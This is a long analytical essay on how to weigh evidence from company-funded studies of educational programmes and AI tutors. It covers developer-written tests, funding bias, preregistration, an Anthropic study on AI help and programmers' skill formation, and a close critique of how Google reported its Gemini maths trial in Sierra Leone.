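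Slavin and Madden, in *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews*, call a test like the company's "treatment-inherent", because it covers material that only the treated group has studied. They imagine a study of Latin lessons that finds an effect of 2.0 SD on a Latin test and zero on an English vocabulary test. The first result shows that pupils who study Latin learn some Latin, but it is no evidence that Latin improves their English, and averaging the two results would make no sense.

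They then looked at studies that the clearinghouse had accepted by February 2008. In seven maths studies, the average effect was 0.45 SD on treatment-inherent tests and −0.03 SD on tests of material that both groups had studied. In ten studies of early reading, the averages were 0.51 and 0.06 SD. These are small samples, but the difference was about as large in the ten studies that used both kinds of test, so it can't be explained by better programmes using treatment-inherent tests more often.

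The measured effect of Daisy Quest, a computer program that trains young children to notice the separate sounds in words, depends heavily on the comparison group. In one study, children who used it scored 0.85 SD higher than children who used maths and drawing software and got no training in sounds. On the same tests, they scored 0.46 SD lower than a third group, whose teacher taught the same skills without a computer. A school choosing between the software and a teacher needs the second figure. The clearinghouse, which averaged mostly treatment-inherent results, gave Daisy Quest its highest rating.

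Knowing who wrote a test is therefore only a rough guide to whether it is fair. A standard algebra exam is unfair if only one group has studied algebra, and a developer's own test can be fair if both groups cover the same content and differ only in how they learn it. Slavin and Madden also object to unusual formats that only one group has practised, such as a test on a computer. The clearinghouse's leaders replied that tests vary by degrees in how closely they match a programme, so nobody can draw a clean line. That is true of some cases, but it is a poor reason for averaging both kinds together when a reviewer could report them separately. (Slavin and Madden developed a reading programme of their own, Success for All, so they had an interest in how reviewers scored its rivals.)

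Wolf and Harbatkin (2023) made the comparison on a much larger scale, with 373 clearinghouse studies and 1,553 effect sizes. As EdCentral describes, they sorted the tests into four groups:

- independent tests of a whole subject
- independent tests of one part of a subject
- tests by the programme's developer
- tests by the study's own authors

Effects were larger on the non-independent tests. Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, put the within-study gap that Wolf and Harbatkin found at 0.24 to 0.32 standard deviations. The gap was not explained by study quality, the type of programme or how faithfully schools carried it out. The independent and non-independent tests seemed to overlap only a little in what they measured, so a gain on a developer's test is weak evidence that pupils will gain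 on the state's test.

The cause of the gap is less certain than the example of the two classes suggests. Halpin and Gilbert (2024), in *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome Measure*, tried to separate a programme's effect on the underlying skill from its effect on particular questions. When they reanalysed pupils' individual answers from 22 randomised trials, much of the gap between researchers' own tests and independent ones disappeared. Gilbert and Soland applied a different adjustment to answers from 32 trials, and the gap fell only from 0.14 SD to 0.12. In one vocabulary test, the effect for the word "settle" was more than 3 SD, compared with an average of about 0.5, although the programme had reportedly not taught the word directly. Researchers may be good at writing questions that suit their programme without copying from it.

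Many of the people who wrote these tests were academics with nothing to sell. A university team that writes its own test can get the same inflated result as a company, while a company that uses the state exam avoids this problem. There are also good reasons to write a test that closely matches what the programme teaches. A general exam may miss something worthwhile that pupils learned, and a developer at an early stage needs to know whether they learned anything at all. The company's test is the right one for a district that wants pupils to know those 40 words, but a district that wants better readers needs the general exam.

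Public ratings of evidence differ in how they treat these tests. Evidence for ESSA (2026), which rates programmes against the evidence standards in a US education law, said in its June rules that tests made by a study's researchers or developers "are not acceptable". Its August revision adds formal procedures for conflicts of interest and guidance on such tests. The What Works Clearinghouse can accept a researcher's own test if all the pupils take it, but has rules against tests that match a programme too closely. A programme may therefore count as proven on one ratings website and not on another.

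### Small samples and weaker designs

Cheung and Slavin (2016) examined 645 studies of reading, maths and science programmes to find which features of a study go with large effects, whoever paid for the study. Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* reports that effects were roughly twice as large in small studies as in large ones, on experimenters' own tests as on independent tests, and in published articles as in unpublished reports. Quasi-experiments also gave larger effects than randomised experiments, by a ratio of more than 1.4 to 1 (Slavin and Cheung, 2017, *Lessons Learned*). Each feature was still associated with larger effects when Cheung and Slavin held the others constant.

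Publication bias probably explains part of the inflation in small studies. Researchers can also look after three classrooms far more closely than sixty schools. Neitzel and colleagues (2018) tested such explanations on the clearinghouse's reading and maths studies and found that even together they did not fully account for the effect of study size.

Dividing a reported effect by a separate simple ratio for each study feature discounts it too much. Small studies often also use their own tests, so the ratios partly reflect the same inflation, and the reader removes it more than once. Suppose the tutor's maker reports 0.40 SD from a small quasi-experiment with its own test. Halving that for the sample, halving it again for the test, and then dividing by 1.4 for the design and by 1.7 for the developer would leave only 0.04 SD.

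Wolf and colleagues arrived at the 1.7 after adjusting for features of the studies and programmes, so small samples are unlikely to explain much of it. The developers' own tests may well explain some, since The Hechinger Report lists them among the reasons for the gap. The rest probably comes from pupils left out of the analysis, extra help for schools and unpublished failures, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. If a company used the state exam and kept every pupil in the analysis, its results would need less discounting than the average developer's, though readers would still not know whether it had shelved another study.

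### What changes for AI products

These estimates come from American reading and maths programmes, mostly from before generative AI. The older software most similar to today's AI tutors is the intelligent tutoring system, which adapts its exercises to each pupil. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025), a meta-analysis of American studies, found an average effect of 0.48 SD on researchers' own tests and 0.20 SD on standardised ones. Only 16 results came from researchers' own tests, and the interval around their average runs from −0.15 to 1.12, so this is weak evidence that such tests show larger effects. Effects differed more clearly by timing, averaging 0.46 SD in tests straight after the programme and 0.16 SD at the end of the school year. Gilbert and Soland also cite a meta-analysis of educational apps for young children that found larger effects on researchers'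 own tests.

The clearinghouse's standards probably make the developer effect look smaller than it would be for a typical AI brochure. The clearinghouse admits only studies with a reasonable comparison group, which would exclude much of what AI companies advertise, such as SchoolAI's comparison of heavy and light users. But the standards also exclude poor independent studies, so the ratio of the effects in developers' studies to those in independent studies could be higher or lower without the standards. It is safer to say that unscreened company studies exaggerate more than screened ones.

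American states test nearly every pupil in reading and maths, so an independent measure is usually available for those subjects. Companies that claim to improve critical thinking or creativity have fewer standard tests to use and more reason to write their own, so their results should be more exaggerated. Measurement is also harder outside the United States. *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes* examined 197 studies of early reading in low- and middle-income countries, where researchers' own tests are the most common kind. A gain of one word read per minute equalled anywhere from 0.03 to 0.55 SD, depending on the study. A ratio between effect sizes from American studies may therefore not mean much in those countries.

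Software companies can collect data cheaply, which could make the effects they report more or less inflated than those in older developers' studies. The maker of an AI tutor can recruit thousands of pupils, which removes most of the inflation that comes with small samples. But it can also run many experiments inside its own product, record dozens of outcomes in each, and publish the most flattering result. It has far more results to choose from than a publisher of printed textbooks had in 1995.

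AI products also change faster than researchers can study them. A trial that began two years ago tested a weaker model than the one now on sale, so even an exaggerated result could understate how much the current version helps pupils. This is a reason to test the current version, because a better model does not make the old study less biased.

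## Is it a fallacy to discount a claim because of who makes it?

The maker of the reading tutor could object to being judged by the figures from drug trials and teaching programmes, because those are averages over many studies and its own trial may be honest and careful. The company might say that the district should either identify a flaw in the trial or accept the result, regardless of who paid for it.

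Logic textbooks seem to support the company. They usually list an attack on the speaker, called an *ad hominem* (Latin for "to the person"), as a fallacy, a common and misleading mistake in reasoning. On this view, a speaker's financial motive is irrelevant to whether the speaker is right, so critics have to show what is wrong with the claim itself. Hitchcock sets out this view in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* before arguing against it.

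Discounting a mathematical proof because of who wrote it is plainly a fallacy. Suppose an engineer publishes a proof that her company's method of sorting a list always puts it in the right order. Any trained reader can check each line. If every step holds, the method works even if she owns half the company, and her honesty can't make up for a step that fails. The company could add that asking who paid gives lazy readers an excuse not to read the paper.

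### What a reader can check and what a reader has to trust

A trial report is partly like the proof, in that anyone can recompute the effect size from the averages and the standard deviation, or compare the conclusions with the results. But the district has to take the company's word that it counted every pupil, chose the test before seeing the scores, and has no second, unpublished trial. Doctors who read the antidepressant articles could seldom have named the flaw, because it was a missing outcome or trial. It is fair to ask someone who doubts a proof to "name the flaw", but a reader of a trial report often can't, even when there is one.

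The district's position is more like that of a juror listening to a witness. *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (Walton, 2010) gives witness testimony as a case where it is reasonable to question someone's credibility, because the testimony depends on the witness's honesty. Walton also considers how far the criticism goes. Suppose a parent who smokes tells a child that smoking is unhealthy. The child may fairly doubt the parent's sincerity, but would be wrong to dismiss the argument altogether, since the parent might have good evidence about diseased lungs that doesn't depend on the parent's habits.

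Hitchcock makes a similar distinction. In a public talk in 2005, a Canadian climate researcher showed a slide stating that almost all criticism of climate predictions had backing from people with much to lose. Hitchcock later asked whether the slide was a warning to examine the critics' arguments very carefully, and the researcher agreed. Hitchcock accepts a speaker's interest as a reason for such care, but says it would be a mistake to treat bias as proof that a position is false.

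The psychologists Hahn, Harris and Corner explain the same idea with probabilities in *Argument Content and Argument Source*. Their Bayesian approach treats a belief as a probability that new evidence raises or lowers. A report should change a reader's mind only to the extent that the source would be more likely to make it if it were true than if it were false. If a company would announce success whether or not its tutor worked, the announcement gives the district no evidence that it did, even if the announcement is true.

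In *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, Yap argues that unconscious biases can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. A reader who dislikes technology companies could easily discount their studies more than the evidence justifies.

Sometimes the district has a company's expert on one side and a critic on the other. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between two such people. If there is excellent evidence that one is biased, none that the other is, and nothing else to go on, Goldman thinks the layperson should place more trust in the second. He cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with company sponsors. (Companies may have picked better drugs, as in the wider evidence on drug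 trials.)

The condition "nothing else to go on" is important. Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be better evidence than the expert's interests, because laypeople can often check a prediction after the event. Few people can work out today whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If the tutor's maker predicted a 12-point gain in three other districts, and fair comparisons there later found a gain of one point, that record should count for more than the company's stake.

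### Honest researchers and a biased literature

Researchers funded by companies often take questions about funding as accusations of dishonesty. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner use medical history and a mathematical model to argue that industry funding can bias a whole field without corrupting anyone in it. This requires only that scientists use different methods and that the more productive scientists get ahead.

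Suppose ten honest university teams study AI tutors. Five use tests close to what the tutor teaches and typically find an effect of 0.30 SD, while the other five use general exams and typically find 0.10 SD. If each team publishes one study a year, the average published effect is 0.20 SD. Now suppose the companies that sell the tutors sincerely prefer the first five teams' methods and give those teams money, licences and usage records. Those teams can then publish four studies a year each, while the others still publish one. The average rises to 0.26 SD, although nobody has changed a method or hidden a result. The funded teams also train more students, who tend to adopt their teachers' methods, so the gap can grow.

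Holman and Bruner's historical case is a group of heart drugs. Doctors believed that suppressing irregular heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent sudden death, and companies supported researchers who measured heartbeats. Those researchers could all have been honest, but when a large publicly funded trial counted deaths instead, more patients died on two of the drugs than on placebo.

A reader can't correct for this by counting how many scientists agree. Goldman points out that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert would be less likely to agree if the claim were false. Five teams that companies picked for their methods would probably agree whether or not the claim was true. Public money doesn't automatically fix the problem either. Holman and Bruner argue that independent funding can make it worse unless it comes with further restrictions, because a public funder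 that rewards productive scientists may choose those whom companies made productive.

### Does everyone have a stake?

Companies can reply that their critics have interests too. Sandman (2017), a risk communication consultant, says experts are always biased by something, whether money, ideology, peer pressure or a wish to stay consistent. The journalist Cornelia Dean gives the example of men with prostate cancer, who often find that surgeons recommend surgery and radiologists recommend radiation. Income may influence these recommendations, but so may a doctor's sincere faith in the treatment he or she knows best.

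Some evidence suggests that good intentions can distort research too. In *White hat bias*, Cope and Allison (2010) examined how obesity researchers wrote about sweetened drinks and breastfeeding. They use "white hat bias" to mean distortion that serves ends people may see as righteous. The economist Jayson Lusk explains in *Do Scientists Mislead?* that, for the drinks, Cope and Allison picked two studies with mixed results on body weight, some statistically significant and some not, and looked at how later papers described them. More than two-thirds of those papers exaggerated the evidence that cutting down on sugary drinks reduces weight.

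Those figures come from the American Beverage Association's *Top obesity researcher charges bias in beverage and breastfeeding articles*. The association represents companies that sell sugary drinks, which is a reason to look at the finding closely. But the evidence consists of published papers, so a sceptic can read the two studies and compare them with what later authors wrote, rather than rely on the association's word.

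The same standard should apply to everyone who writes about AI products. Academics need results that journals will publish, whether they show a striking benefit or a striking harm. A rival firm gains if a competitor's tutor looks bad, and the antipsychotic trials showed how a company can make a rival's drug look worse through its choice of dose. Consultancies that sell advice on adopting AI do well when clients expect large gains or fear being left behind. A teachers' union has jobs to protect, although its members also know how a tool behaves in the classroom. Campaign groups and AI safety organisations depend on donors who worry about the technology, so a frightening result may help them raise money, though many of their staff would believe it anyway.

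This doesn't show that the interests are equally strong. A company nearly always gains from a favourable result for its own product, so the direction of its financial interest is predictable. Academics' convictions vary more, so some of their errors should cancel out when many people study a question. The errors won't cancel out when most of a field leans the same way, as Cope and Allison suggest obesity researchers did. Goldman worries more about such shared biases than about an individual's financial interest, because outsiders can hardly see the shared biases.

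Control over the research matters more than the motive behind it. In the Danish-approved trials, companies could often restrict publication or stop a trial early, and an academic with strong opinions rarely has that power over other people's work. A financial interest therefore seems to differ from a strong opinion in degree, mainly because it so often comes with control of the data and a say over who gets funding. If a charity owned all the data on an AI tutor and could suppress unwelcome studies, its claims would deserve much the same discount as a company's.

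### When a company publishes bad news

If a company's interest is a reason to doubt its flattering results, it is also a reason to take its unflattering ones more seriously. A company may not publish an unwelcome result at all, and if it does, it will usually have checked the result twice and looked for an innocent explanation first. A result that holds up under those checks is unlikely to come from wishful thinking about the product.

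*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study of whether programmers learn less when AI helps them with unfamiliar work, is a good test case. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells the Claude models that many programmers use to write code, and Shen did the research in Anthropic's fellowship programme.

They randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. All used the programming language Python at least weekly, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. Everyone could use the instructions and search the web. The AI group also had a chatbot that could see their code and write a complete, correct answer. Afterwards everyone took a 27-point quiz on Trio, without AI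 help.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 on average, a gap of 0.74 SD. That is about 15%, although Shen and Tamkin call it 17% and Anthropic's own summary gives averages of 50% and 67%. Because the study had so few people, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that chance could easily explain. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while nobody with AI did.

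The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI learned from their own mistakes, since they typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. The four who had it write everything took 19.5 minutes and averaged 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and averaged 65%, almost as much as the group without AI. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those seven may already have been better programmers.

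Some of the study's design choices worked against AI. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster, partly because people without AI struggled with ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin wanted to test knowledge of Trio, so they added syntax hints to the main study. That was reasonable, but it removed some of the work on which AI saves time. Engineer's Codex, a software newsletter, objects that the quiz left out writing code, the skill AI helps with most. Shen and Tamkin had excluded it so that syntax errors would not affect the scores. If a company selling programming courses without AI had published the same paper, readers would surely have criticized both choices.

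Several things also made the result less awkward for Anthropic. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a model made by Anthropic's rival OpenAI. The paper mentions learning modes in both companies' products as a way to keep people thinking. Research like this probably also helps Anthropic's reputation as a careful company. Shen and Tamkin also worry that people will lose the skills they need to supervise AI, a concern AI safety researchers often share. So the finding goes against Anthropic's commercial interest, but not against every interest its researchers have.

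The trial's limits would also be the same whoever had published it. It was small, it tested what people remembered right after about an hour's work, and its chatbot did much less of the work than today's coding agents do. Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 SD, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains came mainly from people who asked for explanations. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 SD, mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. How people use AI may therefore matter more than whether they have access to it, but none of these trials randomly assigned people to use it in a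 particular way.

Companies could exploit the credit that readers give to bad news. Suppose the tutor's maker runs ten studies, of which five show gains and five show none. It publishes the five good ones and one of the others, perhaps about an old version that it no longer sells. A reader sees five successes out of six and a company that seems candid, when the true record is five out of ten. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this with Shen and Tamkin's trial. But while an unfavourable result deserves extra trust, it should add much less to a reader's trust in the company's next favourable one. To judge the company's candour, a reader would need to know what else it had found. Outsiders lack the same information in the dispute over OpenAI's economic research.

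### The cost of discounting too much

A district that ignores every company study will avoid some bad purchases, but it will also miss good tools. If the tutor really adds 12 points a year and an independent evaluation takes three years, the district's pupils go without that gain in the meantime. A similar delay with a medical device could do more harm.

If buyers dismiss any evidence a company paid for, the company also has little reason to run a randomised trial. A trial in sixty schools is expensive, takes at least a year and may fail, while a page of testimonials costs almost nothing. Drug research depends so heavily on industry money that Oostrom recommends keeping the sponsors and requiring them to publish all their results, according to Drug Discovery News' *Sponsorship effect*.

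## What does preregistration fix, and what does it leave open?

Oostrom's recommendation works only if outsiders know which results to expect. They can learn this from preregistration. Before anyone has seen the results, researchers file a public, dated record of what they will measure and how they will analyse it. The practice began in medicine. According to *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025), economists have adopted it rapidly since 2013, when the American Economic Association (AEA) opened a registry for randomised trials.

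Suppose the AI reading tutor has no effect. Its maker gives users and non-users four tests, and compares the scores for all pupils, girls, boys, weak readers and strong readers, which makes 20 results. By the usual standard of statistical significance, each result has a 2.5% chance of looking like a real benefit by luck. If the 20 were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The groups overlap, so the true figure is lower. The company could publish only that result and describe it accurately. If the company had named one test and one group beforehand, the chance would have stayed at 2.5%.

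Researchers have the same kind of freedom in the analysis. They can adjust for earlier scores or not, and keep or drop pupils who missed lessons. Each choice may be defensible, and someone who tries several can sincerely come to prefer the one that shows a gain. With a preregistered plan, researchers choose before anyone knows which version looks best.

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to depart from a plan. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* cites a 2023 survey in which 83% of experimental economists accepted disclosed departures, though they disagreed about how large these could be. The paper treats a departure as a form of selective reporting, because the decision to report it may depend on the result, and offers a statistical correction. A cruder option for readers without the data is to trust the planned results more than the unplanned ones.

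### Do results change when researchers register?

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a public body, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later (8%). All the later trials had registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry, which opened in 2000. None of the earlier ones had registered in advance.

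Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. Without registration, researchers could have presented that outcome as the main result, and about half of the later trials would have looked successful, not far below the share of earlier trials that did.

But registration wasn't the only thing that changed between the two periods. Standard treatment for heart patients improved, which left less for a new drug to add, and researchers may already have found the easiest gains. Kaplan and Irvin also found that industry co-funding made no clear difference to the results. If registration did cause the drop, publicly funded academics had been taking advantage of the same freedom as companies.

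Psychologists have a stricter version of preregistration called a registered report. A journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the result, so neither the researchers nor the editors can select studies for their favourable results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. Results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

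A gap that large is hard to explain without some selection in the ordinary papers. Still, researchers chose the format themselves and may have used it for ideas they already doubted. Many of the registered reports repeated earlier experiments, sometimes because someone suspected the original result was wrong. The comparison also can't separate the effect of fixing the analysis in advance from the effect of guaranteed publication.

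Neither study shows how often researchers keep to their plans. *COMPare* (Ben Goldacre and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, comparing the reported outcomes with those in the trial's protocol or registry entry. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write to the journal. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones, and added about five undeclared outcomes. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters.

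Goldacre and colleagues counted discrepancies but did not measure how much these changed the apparent benefit, so readers cannot use their figures to decide how much to subtract from it. The figures do show that a plan protects readers only if somebody compares it with the paper. Turner and colleagues did this for the antidepressant trials, but only years later. *RegCheck* (2026) presents a tool for making such comparisons in a structured way.

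### Google's trial in Sierra Leone

An outsider can make that comparison for an AI product using Google's Gemini trial, whose 0.258 SD gain comes with a registry entry, two analysis plans and several announcements. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial, which tested Guided Learning, a mode of the Gemini chatbot meant to ask pupils leading questions before giving them answers. Fab AI is an organisation that works on technology for children who are learning least.

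The trial took place in 48 maths classes at 12 government-supported schools in Port Loko District, with 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned about half the classes to use Gemini in two of their four weekly maths lessons, for a total of 12 hours over eight weeks. In these lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked on it in pairs at a shared tablet or computer, and the class then discussed what it had learned. The other classes had their usual lessons.

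Several of the safeguards were strong. An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests, administered them on paper and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. Unlike a test of 40 words that only one group had studied, these tests drew half their questions from the term's topics and the rest from wider maths in those two grades and earlier ones. Teachers in both groups attended the same training before the random draw. The main result is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes light users. Google and Fab AI also state who did the work and who funded it, in more detail than is usual in company studies of AI products. Google DeepMind led the collaboration, Fab AI led the evaluation, a Google researcher led the writing, and the Gates Foundation and Google.org gave money.

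Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations (SD) more than the others, with a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.488. That would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The effect was 0.195 SD larger for each SD a pupil was ahead at the start.

Google and Fab AI also convert the gain into 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning. The conversion is standard, but it depends on how little pupils in poorer countries typically learn in a year, which works out here to about 0.15 to 0.21 SD. The same gain would equal fewer years in a school system where pupils progress faster.

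The trial was also less precise than its designers had hoped. It had only 48 classes, and scores varied more between classes than expected, so an estimate had to reach about 0.23 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.15 SD, the trial could have produced a significant result only by overestimating the effect. Preregistration does not prevent chance overestimates like this, and only further trials can correct them.

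### How 0.258 became 0.380

Google's product page for schools leaves out the 0.258 figure and gives a larger one. Google writes there that using Guided Learning for at least 12 hours moved a pupil from the 50th to the 64th percentile, or 1.8 to 2.5 years of extra learning. Those numbers correspond to 0.380 SD, the trial's treatment-on-the-treated estimate.

As with the imaginary reading tutor, researchers get this estimate by dividing the effect on everyone assigned to the product by the share who used it as intended. In this trial, 69% reached 12 hours, and 0.258 / 0.69 = 0.374. The published figure is slightly higher because the regression estimates that share a little differently. Both estimates have the same *p*-value (0.029) because the larger one uses no new evidence.

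The division is valid only if the whole gain went to pupils who reached 12 hours. If 100 pupils in the Gemini classes gained 25.8 SD in total, dividing that among the 69 who reached the target gives them 0.374 SD each and the other 31 nothing. But if the tool works at all, a pupil who used it for 11 hours surely gained something. If the 31 gained half as much each as the 69, the figure for the 69 falls to about 0.31 SD.

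Google and Fab AI also estimate a gain of 0.016 SD per hour of use. At that rate, twelve hours would add about 0.19 SD, which is half of what the 0.380 estimate implies for the same dose and less than the effect on the average pupil. It can be less than the average effect because the Gemini classes averaged about 15 hours. At 0.016 SD per hour, a pupil would need about 24 hours to gain 0.38 SD.

The hourly figure also depends on the assumption that every hour adds the same amount. It is essentially 0.258 divided by the average number of hours, so it isn't evidence for the report's statement that the more pupils used Gemini, the more they benefited. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign some classes to six hours and others to 12 or 20.

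Google's announcements differ in which number they give and how they explain it. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, put the 0.258 first, and a shorter Google post gave only the 1.2 to 1.7 years. In another post, *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning*, Google gave the smaller figure and then wrote that pupils who reached the recommended use "saw even bigger gains" of 0.38 SD. Nobody had measured those pupils separately and found that they had learned more, though a reader would naturally take the wording to mean that.

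That post also credits the tool with better mastery of "topics like fractions, exponents and prime numbers". The trial's researchers had planned to estimate effects on five areas of maths, but dropped the plan because the test had too few questions on each. Ghahramani compares the 69% who reached the usage target with the 5% typical of voluntary educational software, but in Sierra Leone the teacher scheduled Gemini during maths lessons, so pupils' use was hardly voluntary. Ghahramani also writes that pupils sought understanding in 91.4% of conversations, but doesn't mention that another Gemini model had sorted the conversations.

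### Two plans, one of them late

The registry keeps old versions of each entry, so readers can see what the researchers committed to and when. Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga (2025), all of Fab AI, registered the trial on 18 September 2025 as *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning on Students' Mathematics*. The same day, they uploaded *Analysis Plan*, a short document they called "intentionally high-level". Lessons with Gemini began on 6 October, and data collection finished on 10 December.

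On 27 January 2026, 48 days after the last data came in, Khawar and colleagues updated the entry and uploaded a new plan. A longer plan by Ogando Portela, Valdés Aspillaga and Khawar is undated but is probably the one uploaded that day, because its number of classes and smallest detectable effect match those in the January entry.

| | Short plan and entry, September 2025 | Longer plan and entry, January 2026 (probable date) |
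|---|---|---|
| Timing | 18 days before Gemini lessons began | 48 days after data collection ended |
| Size | 81 classes, about 4,000 pupils | 48 classes, about 2,000 pupils |
| Main result | Final scores, adjusted for earlier scores | Adjusted and unadjusted final scores, read together |
| Effect of use | By share of Gemini lessons attended | By hour of use |
| Subgroups | Grade, English, teacher's knowledge of maths | Grade, English, gender, age |
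| If more pupils go missing from one group | Best-case and worst-case estimates if the gap exceeds 10 points, with emphasis on them if assignment predicts who is missing | Best-case and worst-case estimates only if the gap exceeds 10 points |
| Analysis code | To be published | To be published |

Ogando Portela and colleagues say they finished the longer plan before they had access to the final test data. That is plausible, since Oxford MeasurEd still had to score the tests, but readers can't confirm it from the registry. They wouldn't need that assurance for a plan filed in September.

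The main result passes this check. Both plans include the adjusted estimate, and the September plan names it as primary, so Google and Fab AI did not pick the 0.258 after seeing the alternatives. Another planned analysis, based on each pupil's change in score, gave 0.317 SD, and they didn't lead with that either.

The longer plan, however, also listed the unadjusted estimate as a main result and called for a discussion of any difference between the two. The unadjusted effect was 0.216 SD, with an interval from roughly −0.06 to 0.49, so it was not statistically significant. It appears in an appendix table but not in the report's main text. There is good reason to prefer the adjusted estimate, since the Gemini classes started out 0.12 SD behind on average within the same school and grade, and the adjustment allows for that. The two estimates are also close. But someone who reads only the main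 text sees one clear success and does not learn that the other planned main result was uncertain.

The 0.380 on Google's product page comes from an analysis that is in neither plan. The September plan measured use as a share of lessons, the longer one measured it in hours, and neither set a threshold. The twelve-hour cut-off isn't arbitrary, though, since it is what the researchers asked of teachers.

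The comparison that found a larger gain for stronger pupils was also unplanned. Its result is awkward for Google, which hopes to help pupils who are behind, so Google probably didn't choose it to flatter the product. Both plans did call for results by grade, and those are more awkward still. Grade 7 pupils did slightly worse with Gemini (−0.078 SD), while Grade 8 pupils gained about 0.35 SD. Only 16 classes were in Grade 7, so the small loss may well be chance. But the trial provides no evidence that Gemini helped Grade 7, and that result too appears only in the appendix. The difference between grades may explain part of the pattern by starting level, if Grade 8 pupils tended to start with higher scores on the shared test.

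Google and Fab AI disclose some departures. They explain why they dropped the five areas of maths and note that they compared the grades in one model instead of two. The fall from 81 classes to 48 probably has an innocent explanation. Gemini was open only to pupils aged 13 or older, the researchers excluded classes with many younger children, and most of the lost classes were in the lower grade. But they didn't record the change in the registry until January, so an outsider can't check that they made it before the random draw.

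Outsiders also could not read the plan while they waited for the results. On 9 May 2026, six days before the date on the report, Khawar and colleagues' registry page still listed the plan as unavailable to the public. Both plans later became readable. The registry also publishes a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file, which would reveal any later change.

### Missing pupils and closed data

Of the 1,547 pupils who took the first test, 124 did not take the last one. The ordinary classes lost 73 of 784 pupils (9.3%), and the Gemini classes lost 51 of 763 (6.7%). Another 214 pupils joined during the term and took only the last test. The 0.258 was therefore calculated from the 1,423 pupils who took both tests, not the 1,763 whom Google cites.

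After adjustment, pupils in the Gemini classes were 3.2 percentage points more likely to take the final test. The difference is small but statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps these pupils enjoyed the lessons and stayed. However, in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), the researchers answered "No" when asked whether the loss of pupils from the study was related to their group.

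For this pattern, the September plan called for emphasis on Lee bounds, the best-case and worst-case estimates in the table. To calculate them, researchers remove the surplus pupils from the group that kept more of its members, once from the top of the scores and once from the bottom. Here the surplus is about 20 of the 712 pupils who remained in the Gemini classes. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, removing the 20 best lowers the effect to about 0.19 SD, and removing the 20 worst raises it to about 0.32. So the missing pupils could make the result statistically indistinguishable from zero, but they could not plausibly turn it negative. The longer plan required these bounds only for a gap of more than 10 points, so under that plan the researchers could ignore the problem.

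Anyone with the data could do this properly, but nobody outside the team has them. In the registry's update of 26 May 2026, the researchers answered that no data were available, publicly or on request, and that there were no program files, although both plans had promised to publish the code. There are good reasons not to put children's records online, but those reasons don't apply to the code, and other researchers could work with anonymised scores under an agreement.

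### Choices that a plan leaves open

A company can preregister a question whose answer is of little use to a buyer, and then answer it faithfully. The Sierra Leone trial measured pupils' maths right after a term with Gemini. It was not designed to test whether they still knew more the following year. With older tutoring software, the measured gains had shrunk by the following year.

The choice of comparison matters at least as much. Students in the Gemini classes had tablets or computers, worked in pairs and followed a structured lesson that ended in a discussion, while the other classes had ordinary teaching. Google and Fab AI are open about this and call the package an "integrated approach" in which the teachers were essential. But with this comparison, the trial can't show how much of the gain came from Gemini. A third group with the same lesson format and a free maths program instead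 of Gemini would have helped to separate Gemini's effect from that of the rest of the package, but the registry doesn't require one.

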